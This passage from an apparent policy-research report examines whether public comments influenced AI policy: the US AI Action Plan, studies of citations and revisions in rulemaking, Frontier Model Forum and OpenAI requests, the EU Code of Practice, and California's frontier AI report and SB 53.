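Written comments are also only part of a consultation. Australia received 510 submissions, 63 of which it did not publish, and held roundtables and an online town hall with a combined attendance of 549. The government did not say who attended. If company executives filled the three roundtables with ministers, the published comments would understate business's role.

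### What the comments cite

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that commenters supply. They searched the Federal Register for AI-related calls for comment and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies, where a docket is a file of comments on one proposal or request. Each dealt mainly with AI and had led to a government document, such as a report or guidance. The 40 dockets received 13,698 comments in total.

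Tran and colleagues then dropped the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of the total. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. They also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns. In one pair, an animator and a small-business owner both began by calling themselves "an everyday American" and continued in almost the same words. After some other exclusions, 2,664 comments remained. Firms had written 709 of them, more than any other group.

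The two-page filter makes sense in a study of citations, because one-paragraph submissions seldom contain any. But because of the filter, the 709 can't be used as proof that firms send the most comments. The filter also removes short personal accounts, such as an illustrator's description of losing her clients to an image generator, which are evidence of AI's effects even without citations.

Simply comparing the remaining comments would still be unfair, because if universities write twenty pages and firms write five, universities will cite more sources even if both groups have the same habits. Tran and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate how the number of citations rises with length and compare the groups at the same length. They also adjusted for the usual level of citation in each organisation and each docket. Without this adjustment, a company that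 answered ten calls would count as ten independent companies, and respondents who were asked for references would look unusually careful.

A firm's comment of typical length contained about four citations. The table shows how the other groups compare, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a firm | Range | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1.00 | | 4.0 |
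| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

For submissions of equal length, universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as firms did. The differences among those four groups could easily be due to chance.

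The groups also cited different kinds of sources. The model predicts that a firm will cite 32 government documents, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of firms. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of firms and government documents at more than twice the rate, but they were no more likely to cite research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies send fairly informal comments and leave it to their associations to argue in the terms that agencies use. If so, counting only firms as "business" misses much of the evidence that business supplies.

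Citations measure scholarship better than they measure useful information. When Anthropic told the White House that its tests showed a model getting better at some tasks relevant to biological weapons, it gave officials information that no university could have provided. Developers usually publish such results on their own websites, in reports called system cards. Tran and colleagues would often count a link to a system card as a website, the same category as a news article, and they acknowledge that this category includes technical reports and company blog posts. Firms may therefore supply more first-hand evidence on frontier models than the table suggests.

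Counting citations also can't show whether companies overwhelm officials with technical detail, because a company can write ten dense pages about its own software without citing anything. A better test would measure how technical each comment is, or how long an agency expert needs to check it.

Tran and colleagues make a fairer criticism when they contrast firms' thin citations with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". A company that asks the government to wait for better evidence before regulating can reasonably be expected to show the evidence it already has.

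### Citing their own work

Tran and colleagues also counted self-citations, in which commenters cite their own organisation's work. They expected firms to do this most, because an earlier study of the food industry found that companies referred to their own evidence more than other commenters did. In the AI dockets, about half of firms' comments contained a self-citation, a share that did not differ reliably from those of the other groups.

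Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 (about 5%) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 firms, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. An agency therefore does risk hearing mostly about one organisation's own work, but that risk does not come mainly from companies.

Universities produced 40% of the research that business commenters cited, and firms produced about 16%, according to a table by Tran and colleagues. This contradicts their discussion, which says that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Of firms' 117 citations to their own research, 75 were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. That is a higher share than for universities or civil society, but 117 is a small number. Preprints are also normal in AI research,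 and they made up 42% of all the research citations in the study.

The researchers used language models to extract the citations and identify the organisations, which introduced some errors. In a test on 100 organisations, the software gave 84 the right industry code. A wrong code does not always put an organisation in the wrong group. Random errors would usually make the groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the gap between firms and universities. One regression covers 26 dockets rather than 40, perhaps because the filters left no usable comments in the others.

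The study does not measure influence. Many of the 40 calls have not led to any rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare with the comments. They also included only calls that had led to some government document, which leaves out consultations that agencies abandoned.

### Whether governments respond

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to measuring influence on the AI Action Plan. It uses topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together, such as "grid", "energy" and "permit", and treats each group as a topic. The study compares the topics in letters from individuals, academics, companies and others with those in the finished plan. Individuals were strongly concerned about what AI would do to people's lives, while the other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's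 concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

This is good evidence that the plan resembles what companies wrote about, but weak evidence that they influenced it. Documents can cover the same topic and take different positions on it. Anthropic argued that the law might one day have to require testing, while Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulating model development. Both arguments would fall under something like "regulation", and a plan that discussed the subject would resemble both letters. The plan and the letters also had a common source in the request for information, which had asked about chips, data centres and national security.

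Researchers could check for the common source by running the same analysis on the January 2025 executive order and the request, which both predate the letters. If those documents already resembled the companies' letters as closely as the plan does, the consultation probably changed little. If the plan moved closer to the companies' positions on topics the earlier documents ignored, influence would be more plausible.

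Aaronson and Moreno looked for a different sign of influence, which was whether governments showed what they had done with the comments. They concluded that none of the three had been responsive.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The government said comments had improved the document, and the ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones. But the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. In the United States, the head of the NTIA, Alan Davidson, said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the agency had "listened to concerns", but did not describe them. The consultation was open for another six days, so he could not have been referring to all of the responses. Aaronson (2025) had already examined the American case on its own in *Talking to a Brick Wall*.

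Australia did considerably better. About five months after its consultation closed, it published an interim response that summarised the comments and linked public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. It responded to suggestions from commenters including the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno accept that comments influenced the creation of the expert group, so their conclusion that no government changed its policies in response to what it heard seems too harsh on Australia.

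How well a government explains its decisions also does not establish whether comments changed them. Aaronson and Moreno show that the public often could not tell whether its comments had mattered. They did not test whether companies got more of what they wanted than anyone else.

### What research on binding rules has found

Influence is easier to study when an agency makes a binding rule, because researchers can compare the rule's text before and after the comments. Political scientists have done this for decades without settling how much influence business has.

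Early studies found little sign that participation gave businesses disproportionate influence. Tran and colleagues include among them Marissa Martino Golden's 1998 study of who took part in American rulemaking and whose views agencies heard. However, Golden examined only a small number of rules and could have missed a modest advantage.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different conclusion in 2006. They compared what commenters wanted with how the rules changed, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules but other commenters did not. This is still the best-known evidence for a business advantage. But companies usually ask for lighter rules, and an agency may soften a proposal for its own reasons. If it expects to bargain, it may even propose stricter rules than it wants so that it can give way later. In either case, the companies would appear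 to have won a concession that the agency had already planned to make.

Mass comment campaigns seem to have little measurable influence on final rules, a finding that Tran and colleagues cite from a 2022 study by Steven Balla and colleagues. This helps explain why 9,000 comments from individuals need not outweigh a few hundred from organisations. An official who reads the same letter 5,000 times can see that many people care about the subject, but gets no new information about how to write the rule.

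Alexander Love's 2026 study shows why citations are a risky measure of influence. He examined the comments that agencies cited when explaining 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases, the citation came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. An agency may therefore cite a company often because the company is likely to sue, not because it influenced the rule.

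The other third of the citations did come with a change, but the agency may have made it for other reasons. Love's result is about citations rather than commenters, so it does not mean that two-thirds of commenters failed to get what they wanted.

In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress and found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was no more responsive to powerful members, such as committee chairs, than to others. It was more responsive to higher-quality comments. This is encouraging for a small organisation with a good argument, but the same caution applies because Kinnard measured responsiveness by counting citations in the final rules.

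### Looking inside the rules

A rule can contain hundreds of separate requirements, and an agency may change one while leaving others unchanged. Some recent studies therefore examine individual provisions.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used software to split the rules into obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, and to match each comment to the obligations it discussed. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others.

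A controversial rule attracts more comments and may also be more likely to change for other reasons, so the link between comments and changes does not by itself show influence. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Whether people supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 68% of those with at least one supporter and 62% of those with at least one opponent.

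Fan and Yao then looked at 116 obligations that had attracted many comments and that the EPA had either reworded or changed in substance. Organisations had written most of the comments on 87% of the reworded obligations, compared with 57% of those changed in substance. On this evidence, organisations did not win more of the changes in substance. But the researchers had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organisations, and they have not checked those guesses against human judgement. They conclude that inequality arises mainly before the agency responds, because only some groups have the resources to find the obligations that affect them and argue about each one.

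*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, published by the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that public comments may be better at blocking provisions than at introducing them. Firms were slightly more successful than others on provisions that the SEC adopted, by about 1.2 percentage points. On provisions that it dropped, firms did worse by almost 9 points, while ordinary investors did better by about 7. The article's explanation is that rewriting a proposal is legally risky, so an agency under pressure often finds it easier to abandon a provision. A study of only the final rules would have missed most of the ordinary investors' success.

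Data published by the Yale Journal on Regulation support the same conclusion. Only about a third of proposed obligations survived unchanged into the final rule, and agencies removed most of the rest entirely. The exact share is uncertain because, as Fan and Yao point out, this kind of text matching cannot detect when an agency has rewritten an obligation without changing its purpose.

Agencies seem more willing to clarify a rule's wording than to change its substance. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined economically important rules and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Any score that gives both kinds of change equal weight will overstate how much commenters achieve.

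### From binding rules to a request for information

These results apply only partly to the AI Action Plan. Most of these studies measure influence by comparing the text before and after consultation, which is impossible here because the White House did not publish a draft before asking for comments.

Agencies have a duty to respond to comments on binding rules, but not to comments on a request for information. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, in the Yale Law Journal, describes this duty as still evolving. The agencies Love studied cited comments partly to protect themselves in court. The White House had no such reason to cite anyone, so its silence about a comment is almost no evidence of whether the comment had any effect.

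It is unclear whether these differences help or hurt business. Companies lose some leverage because they can't challenge the plan in court as they could a rule. Research on financial rules that Fan and Yao cite finds that few commenters openly threaten to involve the courts or Congress, but agencies know that large companies can afford to sue. On the other hand, officials who have not yet written anything can easily adopt a new idea, while an agency that has proposed a rule risks a lawsuit if the final version departs too far from the proposal. A well-timed answer to a request for information could therefore achieve more than an equally good comment on a rule.

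The agencies also differ. The EPA and the SEC employ large specialist staffs and work under detailed laws that limit what they may do. The White House office that prepared the Action Plan already had instructions from the president, so comments from any group may have mattered less.

Findings on rules from before 2025 may not describe rulemaking today. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) reports that the administration has restricted public participation in broad and new ways, many of them in environmental regulation, the field Fan and Yao studied.

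Some findings should carry over to AI consultations because they depend more on officials' limited time than on the law. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. An official working on an AI plan has the same reason to prefer a specific proposal to another copy of a form letter. This favours anyone who can pay for specialists, including large companies and their associations, universities and well-funded charities.

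Draft guidance would allow a better test than the Action Plan does. NIST often publishes a draft, collects comments and issues a final version, so a researcher could apply Fan and Yao's method even though the guidance is not binding. Guidance on testing AI models would be a good place to start, because developers, trade associations and civil rights groups all want to influence it. The researcher would record each change a commenter requested, check whether it appeared in the final text, and separate corrections of wording from changes of substance. Revisions to passages that nobody commented on would show how much NIST changes its drafts anyway.

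## Following recommendations into policy

Although the AI Action Plan had no published draft to compare with the final text, outsiders can still take a single recommendation and follow it through other public records. Five questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the government already have the policy? If so, officials may simply have carried on with it.
2. Who else asked for it? If forty organisations made the same request, nobody can credit one of them.
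3. Does the final text match the request in purpose as well as in wording?
4. Have officials credited the submission, or the comments in general?
5. What did the government do afterwards? The plan only advises federal agencies, so they may ignore it.

The best evidence of influence would be a new policy that only one respondent had proposed, that officials credited to that respondent, and that an agency then carried out. Weaker evidence does not rule out influence, because officials can use an idea without saying where they got it.

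### Five requests from the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's submission suits this method because it is short and most of its requests name an agency or an activity. The table compares five of these requests with the plan. The quotations come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI laws and policies. As far as the public record shows, no official has credited the Forum with any of the five.

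| The Forum's request | Earlier policy | Others who asked | The plan, July 2025 | Events to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in measurement science | NIST already did this work | Microsoft, BSA | "Support the development of the science of measuring and evaluating AI models" | NIST drafted guidance on testing, but its centre stopped publishing research |
| Have NIST develop ways to manage risk | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | Many organisations wanted to keep the framework | Many tasks for NIST, and an order to cut three subjects from the framework | Trade groups asked in February 2026 for the framework to stay as it was |
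| Work with foreign testing institutes | An international network, founded in November 2024 | Some other respondents | No such task in the passages on testing or international bodies | The network continued, despite a brief dispute over British access to models |
| Voluntary government testing before and after release | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, TechNet | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Three more agreements in May 2026, and an executive order in June |
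| Testbeds for national security, at places such as Sandia | Biden's 2023 order on AI called for testbeds | OpenAI proposed secure federal testing sites | Testbeds for "piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings" | Unclear |

The passage on measurement science is the closest match. The Forum had suggested NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories for the work, and the plan assigns it to NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies. But these are the obvious agencies to choose, and a House task force had already made a similar request in December 2024. The task force, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, made 89 recommendations on AI. A hearing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that many of them align with the plan, including one to advance AI evaluations. Officials could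 therefore have taken the idea from the task force rather than the Forum.

The Forum and the White House plan both called for testbeds, but for different purposes. The Forum wanted secure places to find out whether a model could help with an attack. The White House wanted researchers to "prototype new AI systems and translate them to the market", in fields such as farming, transport and health care. A search for the word "testbed" would wrongly count this as a success for the Forum. The plan's proposal more probably came from Biden's 2023 order, which had told NIST to work on testbeds with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, the same two agencies that the plan names.

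Comparing the texts would mislead in the other direction on foreign institutes, by suggesting that the Forum's request failed. The request is missing from the relevant parts of the plan, but CAISI kept working with the international network and hosted its members in December 2025. The Forum therefore got much of what it wanted independently of the plan.

The plan gives NIST many tasks, including writing guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations and helping to prepare for AI incidents. However, it directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The Forum had asked for processes to manage threats to national security and had not mentioned these subjects.

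The record is most complete on government testing. The plan's wording is looser than the Forum's, because it omits the word "voluntary" and does not say whether testing should happen before release, after it or both. The plan is also broader on foreign models. The Forum said in one sentence that more testing capacity would help the government understand how others could use them. The plan makes this a task for CAISI, which is to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' systems.

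The plan had some effect on the agreements that followed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives. But the new agreements came ten months after the plan and about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws probably explains the timing better than a passage in the plan does, and certainly better than a letter from March 2025.

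### What the plan's main author has said

Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, was the plan's organising author and decided most of its wording. After leaving the White House in August 2025, he gave an unusually full account of the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said that many of the 10,000 comments were very helpful and a small number extremely so. His example was a set of specific proposals on power for data centres, a subject he needed to learn quickly.

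He also said that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. This matters for the Forum's requests because AI policy was already his subject, so he would have learned less from a letter on why the government should measure AI systems than from one on how a data centre gets connected to the grid. He could have read earlier work by the Forum or its members before 2025, and a search through the comments would miss any influence from that reading.

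Given the dates, the comments are unlikely to have changed much. In the podcast *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), Ball said he had spent four months in the job, so he arrived around the middle of April, a month after the call closed. He told Statecraft that by late April the text was about 75% similar to the published version. Colleagues may have read the comments before he arrived. The 75% figure is a rough recollection, but it suggests that anything sent after April, including BSA's filing in May, came too late to shape most of the plan.

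Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree. He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, while other White House offices saw the whole document about a month before publication. Some of the wording must date from this period, because the plan refers to CAISI, a name the Commerce Department announced only in June. A company that wanted to change a passage at this stage would have done better to persuade someone at the Commerce Department than to write another public letter.

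People also approached Ball directly. He described a flood of messages from strangers, professional contacts and people he had known in high school. None of these messages appear among the 10,068 responses that NITRD published.

His account also shows that a comment can inform an official without changing the text. Dairy farmers' groups raised points about AI that he said he would never have considered. He wanted to include a section on agriculture but dropped it because he was not confident enough about what to recommend.

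Ball is only one witness, and he had reason to be polite to the people who wrote in. But he could easily have said that the public had shaped the plan, and he made a more modest claim. The White House was less informative when it released the comments in April 2025, presenting their "huge volume" as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

### Requests to continue a programme

The Forum asked the government to "continue" several kinds of work. Such a request can succeed only by preventing a programme from ending, so success produces no visible change.

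A programme's survival is weak evidence that letters supporting it worked. Suppose, hypothetically, that a programme had a 60% chance of surviving if the letters had no effect and an 80% chance if they worked. If an observer initially thought both cases equally likely, the programme's survival would raise the probability that the letters worked from 50% to only about 57%.

The AI Safety Institute faced a real threat in early 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as "effectively done for" in February, after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. In early March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). Agencies also had to send the White House plans for further layoffs by mid-March.

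On 10 March eight organisations wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to defend NIST's work on AI. The signatories, listed in FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*, included the Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, two groups that favour stronger safety rules. They warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would make it harder for American companies to keep their lead.

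The letter was well judged for Lutnick. It reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun under Trump, and credited American innovation partly to his own department's "light-touch, non-regulatory approach." It also offered him an alternative to closures, recommending "a reshaped approach" that would connect NIST's expertise to security and economic goals. Americans for Responsible Innovation had been more direct the week before, in a letter supporting the AI Safety Institute by name.

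The outcome looks much like the compromise the associations had proposed. In June Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety" but keeping most of its role. His announcement described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

However, the eight organisations' letter cannot explain why NIST's first round of cuts was so much smaller than 500, because NIST had already dismissed the 73 employees when they wrote it. Courts also limited the cuts at some agencies. After a judge ruled on the government's instructions to fire probationary staff, the National Science Foundation took back about half of the 170 people it had dismissed.

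The institute also had support in Congress. On 23 May 2025, eleven days before the change of name, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role, which they presented as a way to confront the threat from Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Congress decides the department's budget, so Lutnick may have cared more about these two members than about the eight associations.

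Industry letters may have helped save the institute, but a stronger claim is hard to support without an internal record from the Commerce Department. The most persuasive evidence would be a decision to close the institute, followed by a reversal and an official's explanation for it. The February reports came from the press and described a plan for dismissals across NIST.

Requests for more money are easier to check. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), more than 80 organisations, including BSA and Amazon, signed the April 2024 letter to Congress. Despite their very different interests, they agreed on a modest request, which was for lawmakers to give NIST the extra $47.7 million it had sought for research, partly to help it establish the AI Safety Institute. Congress instead funded most of the government for that year at roughly the previous year's level. In 2026, the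 institute's successor still had about $10 million a year.

The AI Risk Management Framework is another test of whether a request for continuity works, because the White House has publicly told NIST to change it. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reports that technology, banking, car and cable associations asked Lutnick in February 2026 to leave it unchanged. Lobbyists feared that NIST would cut parts that officials considered "woke" or associated with Biden. Businesses had spent time and money building their own procedures around the framework, so even a change that made it less demanding would be a nuisance. If NIST keeps the references that the plan told it to remove, the associations can reasonably claim to have influenced it. If NIST removes them and changes little else, the associations' influence will be harder to judge, because they may have cared only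 about the rest of the framework.

### The IAPP's comparison of the comments and the plan

The IAPP made a broader comparison of the plan with the comments. It excluded individuals' comments and looked at the 755 from companies, non-profits, professional associations, academics and state or local governments. It divided the plan's recommendations into those that matched a significant trend in the comments and those that seemed to come from the administration's own priorities, and listed common requests that the plan left out.

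| In the comments and the plan | Mainly the administration's own priorities | In the comments but not the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Opposing "woke AI" | Guidance on copyright |
| Data centres and energy | Going further on chip manufacturing, export controls and defence | A national privacy law |
| Cooperation between government and business, with a large role for NIST | Using federal funding to discourage strict state laws | Guardrails for high-risk uses of AI |

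The submissions and the plan match on broad subjects, which is weak evidence of influence. Amazon and Google asked for retraining, for example, but the plan's passage on workers builds on two executive orders that Trump signed in April 2025, and administrations of both parties had supported such training for years. The IAPP points out that Biden's order on AI also recognised the need for retraining. On energy, the White House went further than most commenters had suggested by proposing to relax environmental rules.

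A policy can also address the same subject as a submission without adopting its recommendation. Many organisations told the White House that NIST's framework was a workable standard, and some wanted to make NIST an independent regulator. The plan relies heavily on NIST but does not make it a regulator. A consumer group that wanted a regulator and a company that wanted voluntary guidance would both find NIST in the final text, but only the company would be satisfied with NIST's role.

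The plan's omissions are more informative, because so many people had asked for what it left out. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented, and numerous organisations, were worried about copyright. The plan does not mention it, though Trump argued in the speech announcing the plan that enforcing copyright should not hold back innovation. Some developers had wanted official guidance on copyright and did not get it, but the omission suited developers better than artists, who needed a change in policy.

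Of the recommendations the White House left out, guardrails are the most closely related to safety. According to the IAPP, even some organisations that shared the administration's wish for lighter regulation saw a need for protections in high-risk uses. The White House offered more research and testing instead of these protections.

The IAPP did not publish how many comments supported each idea, so readers cannot check what it considered a significant trend. It also compared the plan only with the comments, not with what the administration had wanted before the call opened.

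### A request that the plan did not grant

OpenAI proposed exchanging cooperation with government testers for relief from state laws. Because so few others made this proposal, it is a better test of influence than any of the Forum's requests. In the plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate models in partnership with developers, but that passage offers them no legal protection in return.

The plan stops well short of preempting state laws. Agencies that fund AI are to "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions", and may limit funding if a state's rules would make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission is to examine whether state laws interfere with its work. But the White House also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. OpenAI's proposal would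 have exempted any company that joined the partnership from state laws on frontier model security, whereas the plan leaves such laws in force, though a state that has them may lose some funding.

This result does not show that OpenAI had little influence, because officials may have agreed with it but lacked the authority to preempt state laws. Ball designed the plan around actions that agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets, and OpenAI had acknowledged that preemption needed an act of Congress. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. The IAPP concluded that the White House had taken the idea of a moratorium as far as it could without new legislation.

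Trump returned to the subject in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress. This gave the industry more of what it wanted. But in the nine months since the submissions, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and many others had pressed for preemption in public and in private, so little of this can be attributed to the original letter. OpenAI had also proposed relief from state laws in exchange for a company's cooperation with testers, but the order did not include that condition.

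### The EU's Code of Practice

Recommendations are much easier to trace in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because it went through three published drafts before the final version. The Code, which developers can choose to sign, explains how to comply with the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Its section on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

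The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment through meetings and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March. In its opening statement, the experts gave participants until 30 March to respond and promised to use their feedback to improve the text.

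Companies wanted a less demanding Code. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. CCIA Europe, an association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, complained in March that the third draft still included external risk assessments. The US government also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code.

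Two parts of the safety section show how differently such requests can turn out:

- **The list of risks.** Earlier drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that they might consider. The compulsory list now had four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The final Code kept those four, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
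- **Outside evaluation.** This stayed in the final Code, despite the complaints. A developer can go without it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a proper search fails to find a qualified evaluator.

Campaigners blamed lobbying for the weaker passages. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl studied lobbying papers and interviewed people involved. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and more access to the drafting than others, Euronews reported. The two groups had better evidence than critics of the AI Action Plan have, because they could read some of the companies' requests and compare them with successive drafts.

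The link between the two is still uncertain. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Old and simple software can also discriminate on a large scale, so a lawyer applying this definition could have moved discrimination off the compulsory list without hearing from any company. The partial return of fundamental rights in the final Code suggests that civil society groups, which had protested loudly, had some influence too.

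The drafters' own explanation confirms that comments mattered but does not identify whose. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) likewise promised a final version based on stakeholders' feedback, but those stakeholders included developers, publishers, academics and human rights groups, who wanted incompatible things.

The public record also has a gap where it would be most useful, because the experts published no draft between March and the final Code in July. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The Commission had a legitimate reason to talk to them, since a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign. But it could have published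 what each company asked for and what the experts did about it.

Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that groups including Corporate Europe Observatory planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The conflicts were unproven at that stage. If they were real, companies might also have gained influence through the people who summarised the comments, and a comparison of drafts would not reveal this.

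The industry did not get everything it wanted. Businesses pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act after the Code missed its May deadline, and the Commission refused at the time, according to the IAPP. The day after the final Code came out, CCIA Europe said it still placed a disproportionate burden on developers, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. An association has good reason to complain whatever it wins, so this is weak evidence. Meta's decision not to sign is stronger evidence, because refusing meant giving up an easier way to show regulators that it complied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, which suggests that they found the Code acceptable.

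### California's report on frontier AI

California's consultation was smaller, and the group that ran it explained more about how it used the comments. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for advice on governing AI. Their group published a draft in March 2025 with an online form for comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June with a section on the feedback the group received and the changes it made.

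The authors received more than 60 submissions. Industry, academia and civil society each sent at least a quarter, so companies and their associations sent at least fifteen. The table pairs some of the feedback with the revisions the authors listed, but the pairing is an inference because they described the two separately.

| What commenters said | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Some defended rules based on the computing power used in training. Others wanted the report to reject them more firmly. | They strengthened their criticism of relying on computing power alone. |
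| The discussion of whistleblowers needed more detail. | They mentioned protection for people who are not employees. |
| Key terms such as "adverse event" had no precise definition, and reporting would be costly. | They put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, and mentioned that too many reporting systems can cause fatigue. |
| AI companies had done more voluntarily than tobacco and fossil fuel companies, so the comparison was unfair. | They said more about positive incentives, but kept their case studies on consumer products and energy. |
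| The report should cover jobs and particular uses of AI. | They treated these subjects as outside the governor's request. |

This is a better record than either the White House or the European Commission provided. It shows which criticisms the authors considered, and they openly disagree with many of them. The revision on computing power is particularly useful because commenters were divided and the authors moved towards one side.

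The report does not show which side the companies were on. Respondents had been promised privacy on the form, so Bommasani and colleagues summarised the feedback without names. They also attributed their revisions jointly to the feedback, their own further review and rapid changes in the field. Even without the feedback, DeepSeek's success with modest resources could have persuaded them that computing power was a poor guide to risk. A researcher could compare the revisions with the submissions that some respondents published, but the companies that chose to publish may not be typical.

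The report influenced SB 53, the next bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047. Wiener said he had revised the bill to reflect the report's recommendations. Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection are prominent in both the report and the law that Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener's statement is much stronger evidence of influence than the similarity between the two texts, but he was crediting the experts, not the people who had commented on their draft.

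Legislators did not follow all of the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues were wary of thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build an influential model, but SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. Their report accepts size-based exemptions if the aim is to protect start-ups, so this may be a difference in priorities more than a rejection of the advice.

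The report also described third-party evaluation as a key way to make developers more transparent, though SB 53 does not require it. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers pay for regular independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. California publishes every amended version of a bill, and its legislative committees list the organisations that support or oppose it. A researcher could therefore see which companies objected to the audits and whether they dropped their opposition once the requirement was gone.
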